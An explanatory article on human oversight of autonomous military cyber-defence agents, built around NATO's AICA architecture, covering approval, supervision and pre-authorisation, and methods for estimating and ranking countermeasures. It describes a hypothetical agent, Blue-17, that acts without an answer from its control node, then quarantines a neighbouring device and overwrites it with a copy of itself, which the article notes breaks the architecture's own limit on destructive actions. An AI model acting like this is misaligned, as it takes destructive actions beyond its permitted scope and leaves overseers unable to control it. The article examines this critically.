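# Human oversight of autonomous military cyber-defence agents: ranking and approving countermeasures

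## What the agents do and what overseeing them means

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is a program that monitors a military computer or network for signs of an intruder, works out possible responses and carries one out. Its responses can harm the side it defends. For example, switching off a radio to stop malware from spreading leaves the crew without that radio. Human oversight means the arrangements through which people permit, watch, stop or limit such actions.

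In a typical case, a technician doing routine maintenance on an army vehicle connects service equipment that, unknown to anyone, carries malware. The malware copies itself onto the vehicle management system, the computer that controls how the vehicle drives, and does nothing further until the vehicle is on the battlefield. There it spreads to the battle management system, which handles orders and status reports, and then to the radios. The enemy is jamming the link to headquarters, and nobody on board is trained to clean an infected computer.

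*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) follows this infection stage by stage; the jamming and the untrained crew come from its general assumptions. In the timeline, an agent on the vehicle detects nothing when the malware arrives. It then detects an unusual connection between two systems, an integrity violation on the second, and another unusual connection, this time to the radios. It does not detect the malware taking over the radios. The agent assigns the management system its highest probability of compromise only when the vehicle starts to respond oddly. This matters for human oversight because a request for help at that point would go out through radios that the malware already controls, and the agent would not have detected the takeover.

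### Why the agent sits on the vehicle

The architecture comes from IST-152, a research group that NATO set up in 2016 with members from defence laboratories, universities and companies in several countries. The group published a first version in March 2018 and a major revision in September 2019. It assumed that enemy malware will get in. This assumption had some basis, since US government auditors had found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the major weapons programmes that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017. The agent's job is therefore to find malware after a break-in and destroy or degrade it, but not to repair the flaws that let it in.

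In conventional cyber defence, sensors send data to a central site, where analysts and heavier software detect intrusions and fix them remotely. This fails when communications are jammed or when a unit keeps radio silence to avoid detection. A vehicle's crew has neither the skills nor the time to do this work, and an unmanned vehicle has no crew. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, add that systems in battle need a response as fast as their own operation, and that humans cannot make complex decisions that quickly.

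These are assumptions about a future war, and the case for autonomy is strongest where they all hold at once. If malware spreads slowly, there is still time to respond, even when jamming cuts the vehicle off from advice. Advice can reach a connected vehicle, but it may come too late if the attack is fast.

Kott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the agent will leave the friendly computer working. It may disable important software or corrupt data. They would weigh that danger against the death or destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. They also limit destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, to the computer where the agent resides and subject them to rules of engagement.

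### The five functions, and where people come in

The architecture gives the agent five main functions.

1. Sensing and identifying the state of the world. The agent collects logs, network traffic and measurements of its own health, compares them with known patterns, and raises a problem when something does not fit.
2. Planning and action selection. One component draws up possible response plans from a repertoire of actions, and another picks one in the light of the mission's goals. A response plan is a sequence of countermeasures, possibly with conditions attached, that the agent treats as one option.
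3. Collaboration and negotiation. The agent exchanges information with other agents, with a control node or with a human operator when it cannot reach a usable conclusion alone, and tries to agree on a joint one. A control node is a command-and-control post that can observe and direct the agent from a distance.
4. Execution. The agent carries out the plan in order, checks that each action really ran, checks what it did to the surrounding systems, and adjusts the plan if either check fails.
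5. Learning. The agent uses the results to improve the other four functions. Designers can switch this off during a mission, let it record without changing behaviour, or leave it fully active.

The word "countermeasure" has both a technical and a legal meaning. In the technical sense, it is a defensive action on one's own systems, such as isolating a computer or restoring a file. In international law, it is a normally unlawful act that an injured state takes against another state to make it stop or repair a wrong. Disconnecting one's own battle management system needs no such legal justification. The distinction is less clear in the architecture itself, where "active defence" ranges from decoy files to tracing the attacker and, under some circumstances, attack. Permission to take technical countermeasures does not extend to actions against someone else's computer, which are not countermeasures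 in that sense.

The design involves people at several points, but the group did not fully work out any of them. Operators exchange data with the agent through what Kott and colleagues call an "ad hoc human–computer cooperation mechanism", which the agent's process flow does not describe further. "Ad hoc" here probably means "suited to the purpose" rather than "improvised", since the same passage has the agent send its orders to "ad hoc effectors". During execution, if an action has security-critical effects and the agent cannot adjust it, the agent is meant to agree on a change of plan with other agents, the control node or human operators.

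Action selection is the point where a human judgement would count most. This component ranks the plans, "in terms for instance of cost, time to deliver effects, risks", and Theron and colleagues expect that it may have to consult human operators before it settles on one. The architecture lists the three criteria there without defining them. Workable definitions are these:

- Cost is the mission function lost because a countermeasure works as intended, such as the radio traffic lost while the radio is off.
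- Risk is the expected loss from unintended effects: their probability times their damage.
- Time to effect runs from the order to the moment when the countermeasure actually hinders the attacker.

A remote or local human controller must be able to observe, direct and modify the agent's actions "when a need arises and circumstances permit". The second condition weakens this requirement considerably, since the whole design is based on the assumption that circumstances often will not permit it. Kott and colleagues also allow the remote control node to be either human or automated, so an agent directed by its control node is not necessarily directed by a person.

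All of this is a proposal that Theron and colleagues called preliminary, saying that its feasibility and effectiveness against malware remained to be evaluated. The 2019 revision leaves the exchange protocol and the negotiation process unspecified, although a later chapter sketches a simple question-and-answer exchange with the control node. The revision lists the human interface among the open research problems. Its roadmap puts human interaction in the third and last phase, after roughly five years of work on planning, execution and learning, so engineers would have a working agent before they had settled how people communicate with it. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, still describes the architecture as a step towards a structured solution, and mentions a prototype that responded to an indicated attack with a defensive action.

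### Approval, supervision, pre-authorisation and full autonomy

Approval means that the agent may not act until a person agrees, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop. For instance, an agent that is only moderately sure it has found malware reports to an analyst at the control node and waits for instructions. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, a report on the NATO group's 2017 workshop in Prague, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) envisage a similar arrangement for systems that can kill, in which agent and human work as a team and the human has final authority over decisions with lethal implications. This is relevant to cyber defence because the computer that the agent protects may run a weapon.

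Under supervision (a human on the loop), the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. For example, an agent might disconnect a suspicious workstation from a headquarters network, and an analyst might recognise the machine as harmless and reconnect it. Supervision suits this action because the analyst can undo it. It offers much less protection if the agent deletes data that nobody has backed up.

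With pre-authorisation, people permit a class of actions in advance, under stated conditions. Before a patrol, a commander might allow the agent to restore any altered system file from backup whenever the vehicle is in combat. The commander has time to think, but must decide for situations that nobody has yet seen. Pre-authorised actions can also go entirely unsupervised. At the lowest of the four levels of human involvement in the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, the agent runs reflex routines that an operator cannot override and may never hear about. One level up, the agent needs an order or, without one, a default that the operator knows beforehand. The operator can override some of these defaults when communications allow.

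An agent is fully autonomous when it chooses and acts without a person's agreement, without a human watching, and without prior authorisation for that kind of action. An appendix to the architecture illustrates this with a 28-second example, using invented timings, in which no human takes part. An agent named Blue-17 detects malware on its device and requests instructions from the control node. After about three seconds without an answer, it queries two neighbouring agents, and at twelve seconds it decides by itself to block or divert the malware's communications. A late reply from one neighbour then arrives with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has compromised this neighbour, quarantines it, and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

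Blue-17 first asked for a decision, but its default on silence made it fully autonomous. This default is what an agent does when it has requested a decision and no valid answer arrives in time. An agent that requires human approval on paper can therefore act without it whenever the link fails. Blue-17 also destroyed software on another device, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's rule confining destructive actions to the agent's own computer. The main text does let an agent copy itself elsewhere, but only in exceptional and well-specified conditions, and the appendix does not show who specified them.

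Kott doubts that people can usefully step in during a fight. He compares the human supervisor to a passenger in a self-driving car. If a pedestrian suddenly appears, a passenger who grabs the wheel will probably do worse than the car, having lost practice at driving since buying it. Cyber defence is even harder for a human, because events are shorter and there is far more information. Kott would rather have supervisors change the agent's goals, criteria and constraints at their own pace while the agent continues to run.

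This argument rests on an analogy and no trial supports it, but it is persuasive for actions that are over in seconds. It is much less persuasive when the vehicle is parked or when malware is slowly probing for open ports. The architecture also distinguishes these situations. In an emergency, action selection takes one of the first plans available, but otherwise it may wait for more. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Kott himself expects operators to approve or modify the agent's actions when conditions permit. His alternative also leaves people with plenty to decide, because a constraint that a supervisor sets before the next attack works as a kind of pre-authorisation.

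### A vehicle on patrol and a staffed headquarters

How much of this is practical depends on where the agent runs. Theron and colleagues sort military systems by how critical they are and by their circumstances. They leave office systems, and command systems in peaceful circumstances, to security operations centres, where staff monitor alerts from many machines. They say autonomous agents are needed for communications, platform automation, weapons, and command systems in combat. A headquarters network can therefore move from the first group to the second when fighting starts.

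Human approval is at least possible in a staffed headquarters. In their workshop report, Kott and colleagues expect agents at fixed sites to have enough power, processing capacity and connectivity for the most complicated tasks. An analyst can look at the evidence, ask a colleague and watch the results. The greater difficulty is how many people each decision can affect, since isolating one server may stop the work of everyone who depends on it.

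On a vehicle, the communications link is intermittent, and the agent has to run on whatever computing power is left over. In one decision procedure in the workshop report, the agent escalates to a human operator unless it has no path to one or too little time. Sending the question can be dangerous, because it may reveal the agent to the malware or the vehicle to the enemy. In those cases, most of the human control has to come from decisions people made before departure. The crew may still be able to help. A driver who cannot read a network log may know whether the vehicle can do without its radio for the next ten minutes, and the requirement for a "remote or local" controller allows the agent to ask the crew.

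Kott and colleagues also describe a contrasting version of the maintenance malware scenario, in which the vehicle is in camp with a working link. Diagnostic alerts reach the control node, where another agent detects their rising frequency and queries the vehicle. The agent on the radio system, already on alert, rejects any configuration change that lacks elevated privileges. The agents isolate their systems, and the maintenance team finds the malware before the vehicle leaves camp.

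A vehicle can quickly pass from one situation to the other by driving out of radio range, so its agent needs rules for both. Kott asks for a clear protocol for handing responsibility from the remote centre to the agent and back, and for coordination when both are at work, so that their actions do not interfere with each other.

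## Estimating the cost, risk and time to effect of a countermeasure

How well the NATO group's agent ranks its response plans depends on which options are listed and how accurate the estimates of cost, risk and time to effect are.

### How the agent generates options

Planning starts from a repertoire of actions, a database of everything the agent can do and the conditions each action requires. Kott and colleagues fill it mostly with the ordinary work of a system administrator, such as removing software, managing user accounts and scanning for malware. They add deceptions such as fake files and fake network services. The planner then uses two functions:

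- The first, f_a, takes the current state and returns the actions that are feasible in it. If there is no backup, for instance, restoring a file is not feasible.
- The second, f_w, takes a state and an action and returns the states that could follow, possibly with a probability for each.

Kott and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle in combat. A system file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) has changed, and the agent has detected a radio transmission it has never seen before. The function f_a returns three options: do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the entire computer system. For the radio shutdown, f_w returns a state in which the vehicle is still in combat, the file is still altered, and a weapon system is malfunctioning.

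The example does not give the cause of the malfunction. The weapon may depend on the radio, or the malware may have reached the weapon in the meantime. The countermeasure caused the malfunction only in the first case. A planner that attributes the malfunction to the radio shutdown in both cases will overestimate the harm the shutdown does.

The planner applies the two functions again to each new state, producing a tree in which every path is a possible response plan. With ten feasible actions and three possible outcomes for each, every state has 30 branches, so the tree has 27,000 end states after three steps and more than 24 million after five. Kott and colleagues accept that the planner will probably have to prune the tree, but they give no rule for doing so. They do list things the planner should consider, such as how critical each system is and whether the unit must avoid radio emissions.

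Pruning matters for human oversight because nobody can approve an option that the planner has discarded. The three options above include nothing between switching off one radio and switching off every computer. Yet in another example from the same chapter, also about a changed system file, the agent restores the file from a backup. Kott and colleagues say they greatly simplified the first example, but a real planner could leave out the milder option in the same way. One safeguard would be to keep "do nothing" and the least disruptive feasible action on every list.

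Designers can write f_a and f_w as rules or train neural networks to compute them, and update them when the vehicle comes in for overhaul. Kott and colleagues also consider a single network that predicts future states without building a tree, which would leave a reviewer with no tree to inspect. When there is no time for these computations, Kott expects the agent to fall back on simple rules such as "if this happens, do that". Whoever writes the rules then has to make the estimates before the mission.

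The estimates should describe the plan that the agent will carry out, because action selection removes steps that do not fit the situation and adds preparatory or precautionary ones. For example, saving a copy of a file before overwriting it lowers the risk but takes extra time.

### Mission models and the six kinds of cyber effect

Estimating a countermeasure's cost requires knowing what the mission loses when a computer stops working. *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection* (2014) criticises earlier automatic response methods for selecting countermeasures without analysing their impact, and warns that a bad choice can be disastrous for the organisation.

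MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, developed a method for working out such losses. In *Evaluating the Impact of Cyber Attacks on Missions*, Musman, Temin and colleagues describe a mission as a sequence of activities, each of which needs certain people, machines and information. Software simulates the mission and calculates a measure of success, such as the number of targets destroyed. To assess an attack, an analyst changes the model to reflect the damage, runs it again and compares the two results.

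There are too many attack techniques to model one by one. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) cites a public catalogue of over 80,000 known vulnerabilities and another of over 500 attack patterns. MITRE's method therefore models only the effects of a successful attack on a system, grouped into six kinds.

| Effect | What happens to the system | Example |
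|---|---|---|
| Degradation | It becomes slower, carries less or delivers poorer data | Malware uses up a server's processing power |
| Interruption | It becomes unavailable | The attacker jams a wireless link |
| Modification | Its data, software or components change | The attacker replaces a system file |
| Fabrication | False information or fake components enter it | The attacker replays old messages |
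| Unauthorised use | The attacker uses it for illegitimate purposes, often to prepare another effect | The attacker raises an account's privileges |
| Interception | The attacker gains access to its information | A hidden program records keystrokes |

Degradation is a matter of degree, while the model treats the other five as all or nothing.

Countermeasures can affect one's own systems in some of the same ways as attacks. Isolating a computer interrupts its services, filtering traffic may degrade a link, and restoring an older file modifies it. A designer can therefore replace the attack in the model with the countermeasure and calculate its cost. Musman and colleagues suggest using their techniques to prepare a playbook of responses in advance. At the time, this was also the only practical way to use them, because an analyst had to alter the model by hand for each incident and run the simulation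 many times.

The model's results depend heavily on timing. In one example, a commander has to choose a weapon against a target that may soon move away. An attack on the network cuts off the data about airborne weapons, so the commander can continue with ground weapons alone or wait. The commander could wait ten minutes and lose nothing compared with continuing at once. If the staff then expected the data back within another ten minutes, waiting longer was worthwhile. A countermeasure that interrupts the same link for eight minutes would therefore harm the mission much less than one that interrupts it for an hour.

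*Approaches to Modeling the Impact of Cyber Attacks on a Mission* (Kott, Lange and Ludwig, 2017) describes similar findings from AMICA, a simulation of the headquarters that plans an air campaign's daily flights. When an attack halved the performance of the planners' systems, their output did not fall, because they could still keep up with their workload. Cutting the external network reduced the number of completed flight plans by a tenth only if the outage lasted more than three weeks. Attacks that altered data affected the mission only after the day's last consistency check, at around midday.

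A permanent label such as "mission-critical" doesn't capture these differences. Musman and colleagues criticise the US Department of Defense for using such labels, since a system may be vital in one phase of a mission and hardly matter in the next. An agent that relies on the label may rule out switching off a computer even when nobody needs it.

### Cost: what the mission loses on purpose

The cost of a countermeasure depends on which functions it removes and for how long, including the time needed to undo it. Reconnecting an isolated computer may take a few seconds, but after a full shutdown the crew has to wait for every system to restart. Some losses are permanent even when the countermeasure can be undone. For example, switching a radio back on does not recover a warning that headquarters sent while it was off.

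Services also depend on each other, so a loss in one place spreads. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a method by Jakobson that gives every asset, service and mission an operational capacity between 0 and 1, and passes losses upwards through a graph of dependencies. Suppose one radio has a capacity of 0.4 and another has 1.0. A service that can use either radio keeps a capacity of 1.0, but one that needs both falls to 0.4. *Who Touched my Mission*, by Sun, Singhal and Liu, uses Bayesian networks, which link events through conditional probabilities, to calculate the impact on a mission as a probability.

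All of these methods fail if the graph lacks a dependency. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026) lists several dependencies that are easy to miss when factories recover from ransomware, including time synchronisation, certificate services and the accounts that programs use to log in to each other. On a vehicle, isolating a computer that looks unimportant could stop the radios if that computer also supplies the time signal for their encryption.

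The people who run a network may not know how it works. Kott, Lange and Ludwig describe a European project, PANOPTESEC, that tested automated analysis on a replica of an Italian water and energy company's systems. The operators believed that their control workstations reached the substations through one communication server. The analysis showed that every workstation first contacted the backup server, which refused the request, and then contacted the main one. An agent that isolated the seemingly idle backup server might have left every workstation waiting for that refusal instead of contacting the main server.

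Researchers disagree about whether software can find such dependencies reliably. The PANOPTESEC team found many that human operators had missed, but nobody had fully validated its models. A team connected with AMICA tested several automated tools and found that they missed too many real dependencies and reported too many false ones. Experts then mapped a large military organisation by hand, which took more than seven person-years and needed further work whenever the network changed. For an autonomous agent, missing a real dependency is more dangerous than reporting a false one, because it leads the agent to underestimate the harm a countermeasure would do.

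Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis*, call it impractical to assess every system and mission in the US Air Force comprehensively. *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2018), a NATO workshop report, adds that existing methods for assessing mission dependencies are not detailed or accurate enough. A single vehicle is much easier to model. Kott and colleagues expect that designers can establish what normal operation is, since most army systems have precisely defined operating parameters. One model might then serve many vehicles of the same type, as long as somebody updates it when repairs or new software make them differ.

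When designers have no measurements, they ask experts for estimates. Kott, Lange and Ludwig write that this usually means asking presumed experts for a number, such as a conditional probability, and they doubt that the answers are accurate. They also object to abstract scores, because an impact of "73 points" is hard to interpret and an operator may still reach a key goal when the mission has supposedly failed by 70%. They suggest measuring losses in tangible terms, such as bandwidth or delay, or by the cost of returning the mission to the desired state.

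A single cost figure also involves a value judgement. Kott and colleagues give the agent several goals, including the crew's safety and the mission's tactical objective, and accept that their relative importance changes during a mission. A commander should decide how to weigh these goals against each other, and software engineers should not make that decision by default when they fill in a table.

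### Risk: what may go wrong by accident

A countermeasure's risk is the sum of the expected losses from its possible unintended effects. For example, if isolating a computer has a 10% chance of crashing the navigation software, and the crash would cause a loss of 50 units, this adds 5 units to the risk. If tests later show that the crash happens every time, the loss should count towards cost instead of risk.

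Kott and colleagues ask that each action either complete all its operations or change nothing, so that the agent does not leave a system half altered. Their agent also stores patterns of how one state leads to another, with a confidence estimate for each. A low confidence estimate should increase the risk figure, or at least widen its range.

Tests are the best source for these probabilities. Kott and colleagues suggest that an agent on a parked vehicle could try harmless actions, such as closing and reopening a network port, and record what happens. It might learn that closing a certain port shuts down an internal communication system. They admit that this would be inappropriate in most military situations, and a test vehicle or a replica seems a better place for such tests.

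A countermeasure can still carry risk even if it has never failed in testing. If testers isolate a computer 30 times and nothing goes wrong, the true probability of failure could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a failure could cause a loss of 50 units, the risk (probability multiplied by loss) is between 0 and 5 units.

Tests on a healthy computer can also mislead because malware may interfere with the countermeasure. A backup may contain the same malware as the file it is meant to replace. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* therefore recommends choosing a restore point based on evidence, such as when the compromise began and which credentials the attacker may have, rather than using the latest one by default. Records of past incidents can mislead for a different reason, which is that they show how earlier malware behaved, and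 the next attacker may have read about the same incidents.

A single risk figure does not show how bad the worst outcome is. A 50% chance of losing 10 units and a 5% chance of losing 100 both give a risk of 5. If losing 100 units means losing the vehicle, a commander may treat the two options very differently. The estimate should therefore include the worst plausible outcome as well as the average.

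### Time to effect, and whether the countermeasure works at all

A countermeasure often hinders the attacker only some time after it has been carried out. The agent may restore a file in five seconds, but a program already running can keep using the altered version in memory until it restarts. Disabling an account may not end the attacker's open sessions. Sometimes the effect comes before the countermeasure is complete. Disconnecting a computer immediately hinders an attacker who is controlling it remotely, even if the rest of the plan includes a scan that takes several minutes.

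Booker and Musman simulate a small network in which attacker and defender take turns. If the defender starts to reset a computer before the attack completes, the attack fails. On a real computer, the attack can finish while the reset is still running, so a planner that used the same rule would overrate slow countermeasures.

Their model also measures time in turns, and the timings in the NATO group's 28-second example are invented, so designers have to measure times to effect themselves on the actual equipment, with the processors busy and the links working badly. The slowest results matter more than the average, since a countermeasure that usually takes 20 seconds but sometimes takes a minute may take effect too late when it is most needed. Time to effect is measured from the order, so it does not include detection or human review.

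A fast countermeasure may still fail to stop the attack. In another simulation by Booker and Musman, an attacker steals a user's credentials and uses them to enter a file server. Restoring the server removes the attacker, who can then return with the same credentials. Disabling the account blocks the attack completely. The estimate must therefore be the chance of stopping the whole attack, not just of repairing one computer. Exercises in which a friendly team plays the attacker can provide this estimate, but only for the kinds of attack the team tries.

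### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a vehicle is on patrol and its agent finds a changed system file on one computer. All the numbers in this example are invented. The first three describe the alarm and the attack:

- q = 0.7 is the chance that the alarm is real.
- L = 100 is the loss if the attack completes.
- T = 60 seconds is the attacker's mean time to completion.

Each option has a cost C, a risk R, a time to effect t, and a chance e of stopping the attack if it takes effect in time.

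| Option | C | R | t | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Restore the file | 2 | 1 | 20 s | 0.6 |
| Isolate the computer | 15 | 5 | 2 s | 0.9 |
| Shut everything down | 60 | 5 | 10 s | 1.0 |

The loss L sets the scale for C and R. If 100 units stand for the loss of everything the vehicle contributes to the mission, isolating the computer, at 15, harms the mission about as much as losing 15% of that contribution. Without this reference point, the figures would be as hard to interpret as the 73 points. The same problem arises in research models. In their small network, Booker and Musman deduct 30 points from the defender for resetting one computer, 50 for resetting all of them and 800 if the attacker reaches a target, values they say they chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

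Doing nothing has no direct cost, but an attack that nobody stops may complete, and q and L account for that danger. Restoring the file has a low cost and disturbs little, but it is slow and may not work, since the malware could also exist elsewhere or change the file again. Isolation is the fastest option. A full shutdown always stops the attack in this example, which is a simplification because some malware survives a restart.

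The chance that an alarm is real depends both on the detector's accuracy, with which it is easily confused, and on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 90% of cases with an attack and 10% of cases without one. If a fifth of cases are attacks, 18% of cases are correct alarms and 8% are false ones, so the chance that an alarm is real is 18 out of 26, or about 0.7. If only one case in a hundred is an attack, the same detector gives a chance of about 0.08. An agent that keeps using 0.7 when the camp is quiet and attacks are rare will take far too many drastic actions.

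The time an attacker will take is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on someone who is trying to be unpredictable. In the AMICA simulation, the share of flight plans with undetected malicious changes ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on how agile and skilled the modelled attacker was. A mean of 60 seconds is also a poor guide to any single attack, which might finish in five seconds or five minutes.

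### Using ranges when the evidence is thin

Few of these estimates are certain enough to give as a single value. When there is little evidence, the designer should enter a range and note what would narrow it. The ranges below are invented, as are the values they replace.

| Estimate | Single value | Range | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarm is real | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 | Better records of how common attacks are |
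| Cost of isolating the computer | 15 | 5 to 40 | Knowing whether the crew needs it now |
| Risk of isolating the computer | 5 | 0 to 5 | More than 30 trials |
| Time to restore the file | 20 s | 12 to 45 s | Measurements on a busy system |
| Chance that restoring stops the attack | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.8 | Analysis of the malware |

The first range comes from the detector above, assuming that 10% to 30% of the cases it examines are attacks. The estimated risk of isolation is based on the 30 trials without a failure, and its single value of 5 is the cautious end of the range.

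The crew can resolve some of this uncertainty during the mission. The cost of isolating the computer may be 5 when the vehicle is waiting at the roadside and 40 when the crew is receiving orders through that computer. A crew member who knows nothing about malware can tell the agent which situation applies. Nobody on board can say whether restoring the file will stop an unfamiliar attack, so the range for that estimate stays wide until specialists have examined the malware.

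The agent should use both ends of each range when it ranks countermeasures, since the best option at the low end may not be the best at the high end. Experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. It helps to ask them for the lowest and highest plausible values before a best guess. It also helps to record who gave each estimate and on what evidence, so that others can later check it against what happened.

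## Ranking the options and choosing a plan

Once the agent has estimates for every option, it has to rank them. Kott and colleagues leave this to a "multicriteria analysis" and do not specify one. Their chapter on planning also replaces cost with efficacy among its three criteria. A ranking needs both cost and efficacy, because a full shutdown may come first if cost is ignored, since it always stops the attack, and doing nothing tends to come first if efficacy is ignored, since it has no cost or risk.

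### Hard limits and weighted scores

The simplest ranking begins with limits that no option may break. A commander might forbid the agent from switching off the last working radio, or from transmitting while the unit is hiding. A limit rules out any option that breaks it, however fast or effective that option is, so limits are appropriate when no benefit could make up for the loss.

Limits work badly for losses that people would accept for a good enough reason. In the worked example, isolating the computer causes a loss of 15 and restoring the file causes a loss of 2. A limit of 10 would rule out isolation, even though isolation is much more likely to stop the attack. The designer also has to decide which estimate the limit applies to. The estimated loss from isolation ranges from 5 to 40, so a limit of 20 would allow isolation if applied to the single value of 15 but rule it out if applied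 to the high end. Using the high end is safer when the limit protects something the crew cannot do without.

A weighted score can then rank the remaining options. The agent rates each option on every criterion from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, multiplies each rating by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. If cost, risk, time to effect and the chance of failure count equally, and the agent compares only the three options that involve doing something, isolation scores 0.37, restoring the file 0.50 and a full shutdown 0.61, so isolation ranks first. If the planner drops the shutdown from the list, however, isolation and restoration tie at 0.50, even though neither has changed. Isolation's cost of 15 was rated low when the scale ran up to the shutdown's 60, but without the shutdown isolation is the most expensive option and is rated 1 on cost.

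When the ends of each scale depend on the options being compared, the planner can change which option ranks first by adding or removing one that nobody would choose. Designers can prevent this by fixing the ends beforehand, for instance at 0 and 100 units of cost.

Some designers use labels instead of numbers. *Survivor* (2019), a paper on intrusion response for ordinary operating systems, uses labels such as "low" and "high". Labels are easier to understand, and numbers require accurate asset values and records of past intrusions, which *Survivor* assumes are missing. It acknowledges that labels are prone to bias and inaccuracy. On a vehicle, they could also hide an important difference, because the disruption from isolating one computer and from shutting down all of them might both be rated "high".

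### Return on response investment

Other methods rank responses by return on investment, a measure from accounting. *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) compares several of these methods, including a system for cloud computers that picks the countermeasure with the highest return.

Kheir and colleagues introduced a version for intrusion response in 2010, the return on response investment (RORI). It also counts the damage that the response does. *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection* gives the formula as

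RORI = [(ICb − RC) − OC] / (CD + OC) × 100

Here ICb is the loss from the intrusion if nobody responds, RC the combined loss from intrusion and response, OC the cost of setting up the response, and CD its collateral damage. For doing nothing, OC and CD are both zero, so the formula divides by zero and the most basic alternative has no score. A later version solves this problem:

RORI = (ALE × RM − ARC) / (ARC + AIV) × 100

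ALE is the expected yearly loss without a response, RM the share of the risk that the response removes, ARC the yearly cost of the response, and AIV the yearly value of the infrastructure.

The same paper applies this version to a company that found malware on one of its 1,800 unprotected workstations. The expected yearly loss (ALE) was €100,000 and the infrastructure value was €75,000. The net benefit in the last column is ALE × RM minus the cost.

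| Option | Yearly cost | Risk removed | RORI | Yearly net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €0 | 0% | 0% | €0 |
| Protect the infected computer | €17 | 1% | 1.31% | €983 |
| Protect 1,100 workstations | €18,700 | 39% | 21.66% | €20,300 |
| Protect all 1,800 | €40,600 | 65% | 21.11% | €24,400 |

The paper recommends protecting 1,100 workstations because that option has the highest index, but protecting all 1,800 would leave the company €4,100 a year better off. The ranking also depends on the infrastructure value, which is the same for every option. If that value were €100,000 instead of €75,000, protecting all 1,800 would have the highest index.

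For an agent that picks one plan for one incident, the difference between benefit and cost is a better guide than a ratio. A ratio makes sense for a company that can invest the money it saves in something else with a similar return, but the agent has no such use for what it saves. The paper reports that three to four hours of discussion and simple simulation were enough to estimate the inputs. That is quick for an office, but it means a vehicle's figures have to be ready before it leaves.

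### Discarding options that another one beats

Pareto ranking discards an option if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The options that remain form the Pareto-efficient set. The method requires no weights, but it usually leaves several options to choose from.

In the worked example, isolation is cheaper and faster than a full shutdown and carries the same risk, so Pareto ranking eliminates the shutdown if the criteria are cost, risk and time. Adding the chance of success once the countermeasure takes effect keeps the shutdown on the list, because it always works and isolation works 90% of the time. But a countermeasure has to work before the attack completes. Under the assumptions explained below, isolation stops about 87% of real attacks in time and the slower shutdown about 85%. If the chance of stopping an attack in time replaces the chance of success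 as a criterion, the shutdown is eliminated again. Pareto ranking can thus depend on the choice of criteria as much as a score depends on its weights.

Motzek, Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues (2017), in *Selection of Pareto-efficient response plans based on financial and operational assessments*, used the method on data from an energy distribution company. They combined twelve actions into 797 response plans against an attacker who steals or corrupts a database. For each plan, they calculated its RORI and the probability that the plan itself would disrupt the company in the short, medium and long term.

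Ranking plans by RORI alone hid large differences in disruption. Patching the web server had a RORI of 15.80 and patching the file server 15.81, but their chances of causing disruption in the medium term were 6.6% and 37.2%. Across all the plans, RORI had almost no correlation with the probability of disruption. The plan with the highest RORI combined nine actions, but Motzek and colleagues preferred one with six.

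| Plan | RORI | Short-term disruption | Medium-term disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, reconfiguring a single device | 63.3 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Six actions | 82.9 | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| Nine actions | 97.1 | 40.8% | 40.2% |

None of the three plans causes long-term disruption, and none beats another on every measure, so Pareto ranking alone is not enough to choose between them. Motzek and colleagues therefore start by requiring the best value on each measure, then relax every requirement by the same percentage of that measure's possible range until at least one plan meets them all. The six-action plan was the first to qualify, when the requirements had been relaxed by 14.75%.

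This treats a loss of 14.75% of the RORI range as equal to a 14.75-point rise in the probability of disruption, which is a value judgement, although they present it as a way to avoid favouring any one measure. A manager who would give up some financial return to avoid more than doubling the chance of disruption could reasonably choose the single action. The comparison also uses predicted effects, with costs and effectiveness that came partly from experts, so it does not show how the plans would have performed against an attacker.

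When estimates are ranges, the agent should discard an option only if another beats it across those ranges. Otherwise it may discard the better option because of an error in a single number.

### Expected loss

Expected loss expresses every criterion in the same unit and accounts for the attack's likelihood. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, by Lee, Fan and colleagues, proposed a simple forerunner in which the defender responds only if the attack would cause at least as much loss as the response. They tested it on simulated military network traffic released by a US evaluation programme in 1998.

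On their scale, an attacker who takes full control of a computer does 100 units of damage, and the burden of responding is 40 or 60 units. Probing a network does 2 units of damage, and the burden of responding is 5 or 7. Their system therefore logged probes without responding to them and responded to everything else. Depending on the detection model, it prevented 87.8% to 95.8% of the avoidable loss, compared with 71.4% to 78.5% when it responded to every alarm. These percentages are optimistic because the calculation treats every correct response as preventing all the damage, but they suggest that responding to everything is wasteful.

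The rule by Lee and colleagues does not consider whether the alarm is real. That did little harm in their test, where the models misclassified fewer than 0.2% of connections. It matters more when false alarms are common, so the worked example uses a fuller formula:

expected loss = C + R + qL[1 − e·exp(−t/T)]

The cost C and the risk R apply whether or not the alarm is real. The term exp(−t/T) is the chance that a real attack is still running when the countermeasure takes effect. Multiplying it by e, the chance that the countermeasure then works, gives the chance of stopping the attack. The term in square brackets is the chance that the attack succeeds despite the countermeasure, and qL is the chance q that the alarm is real times the loss L from a completed attack.

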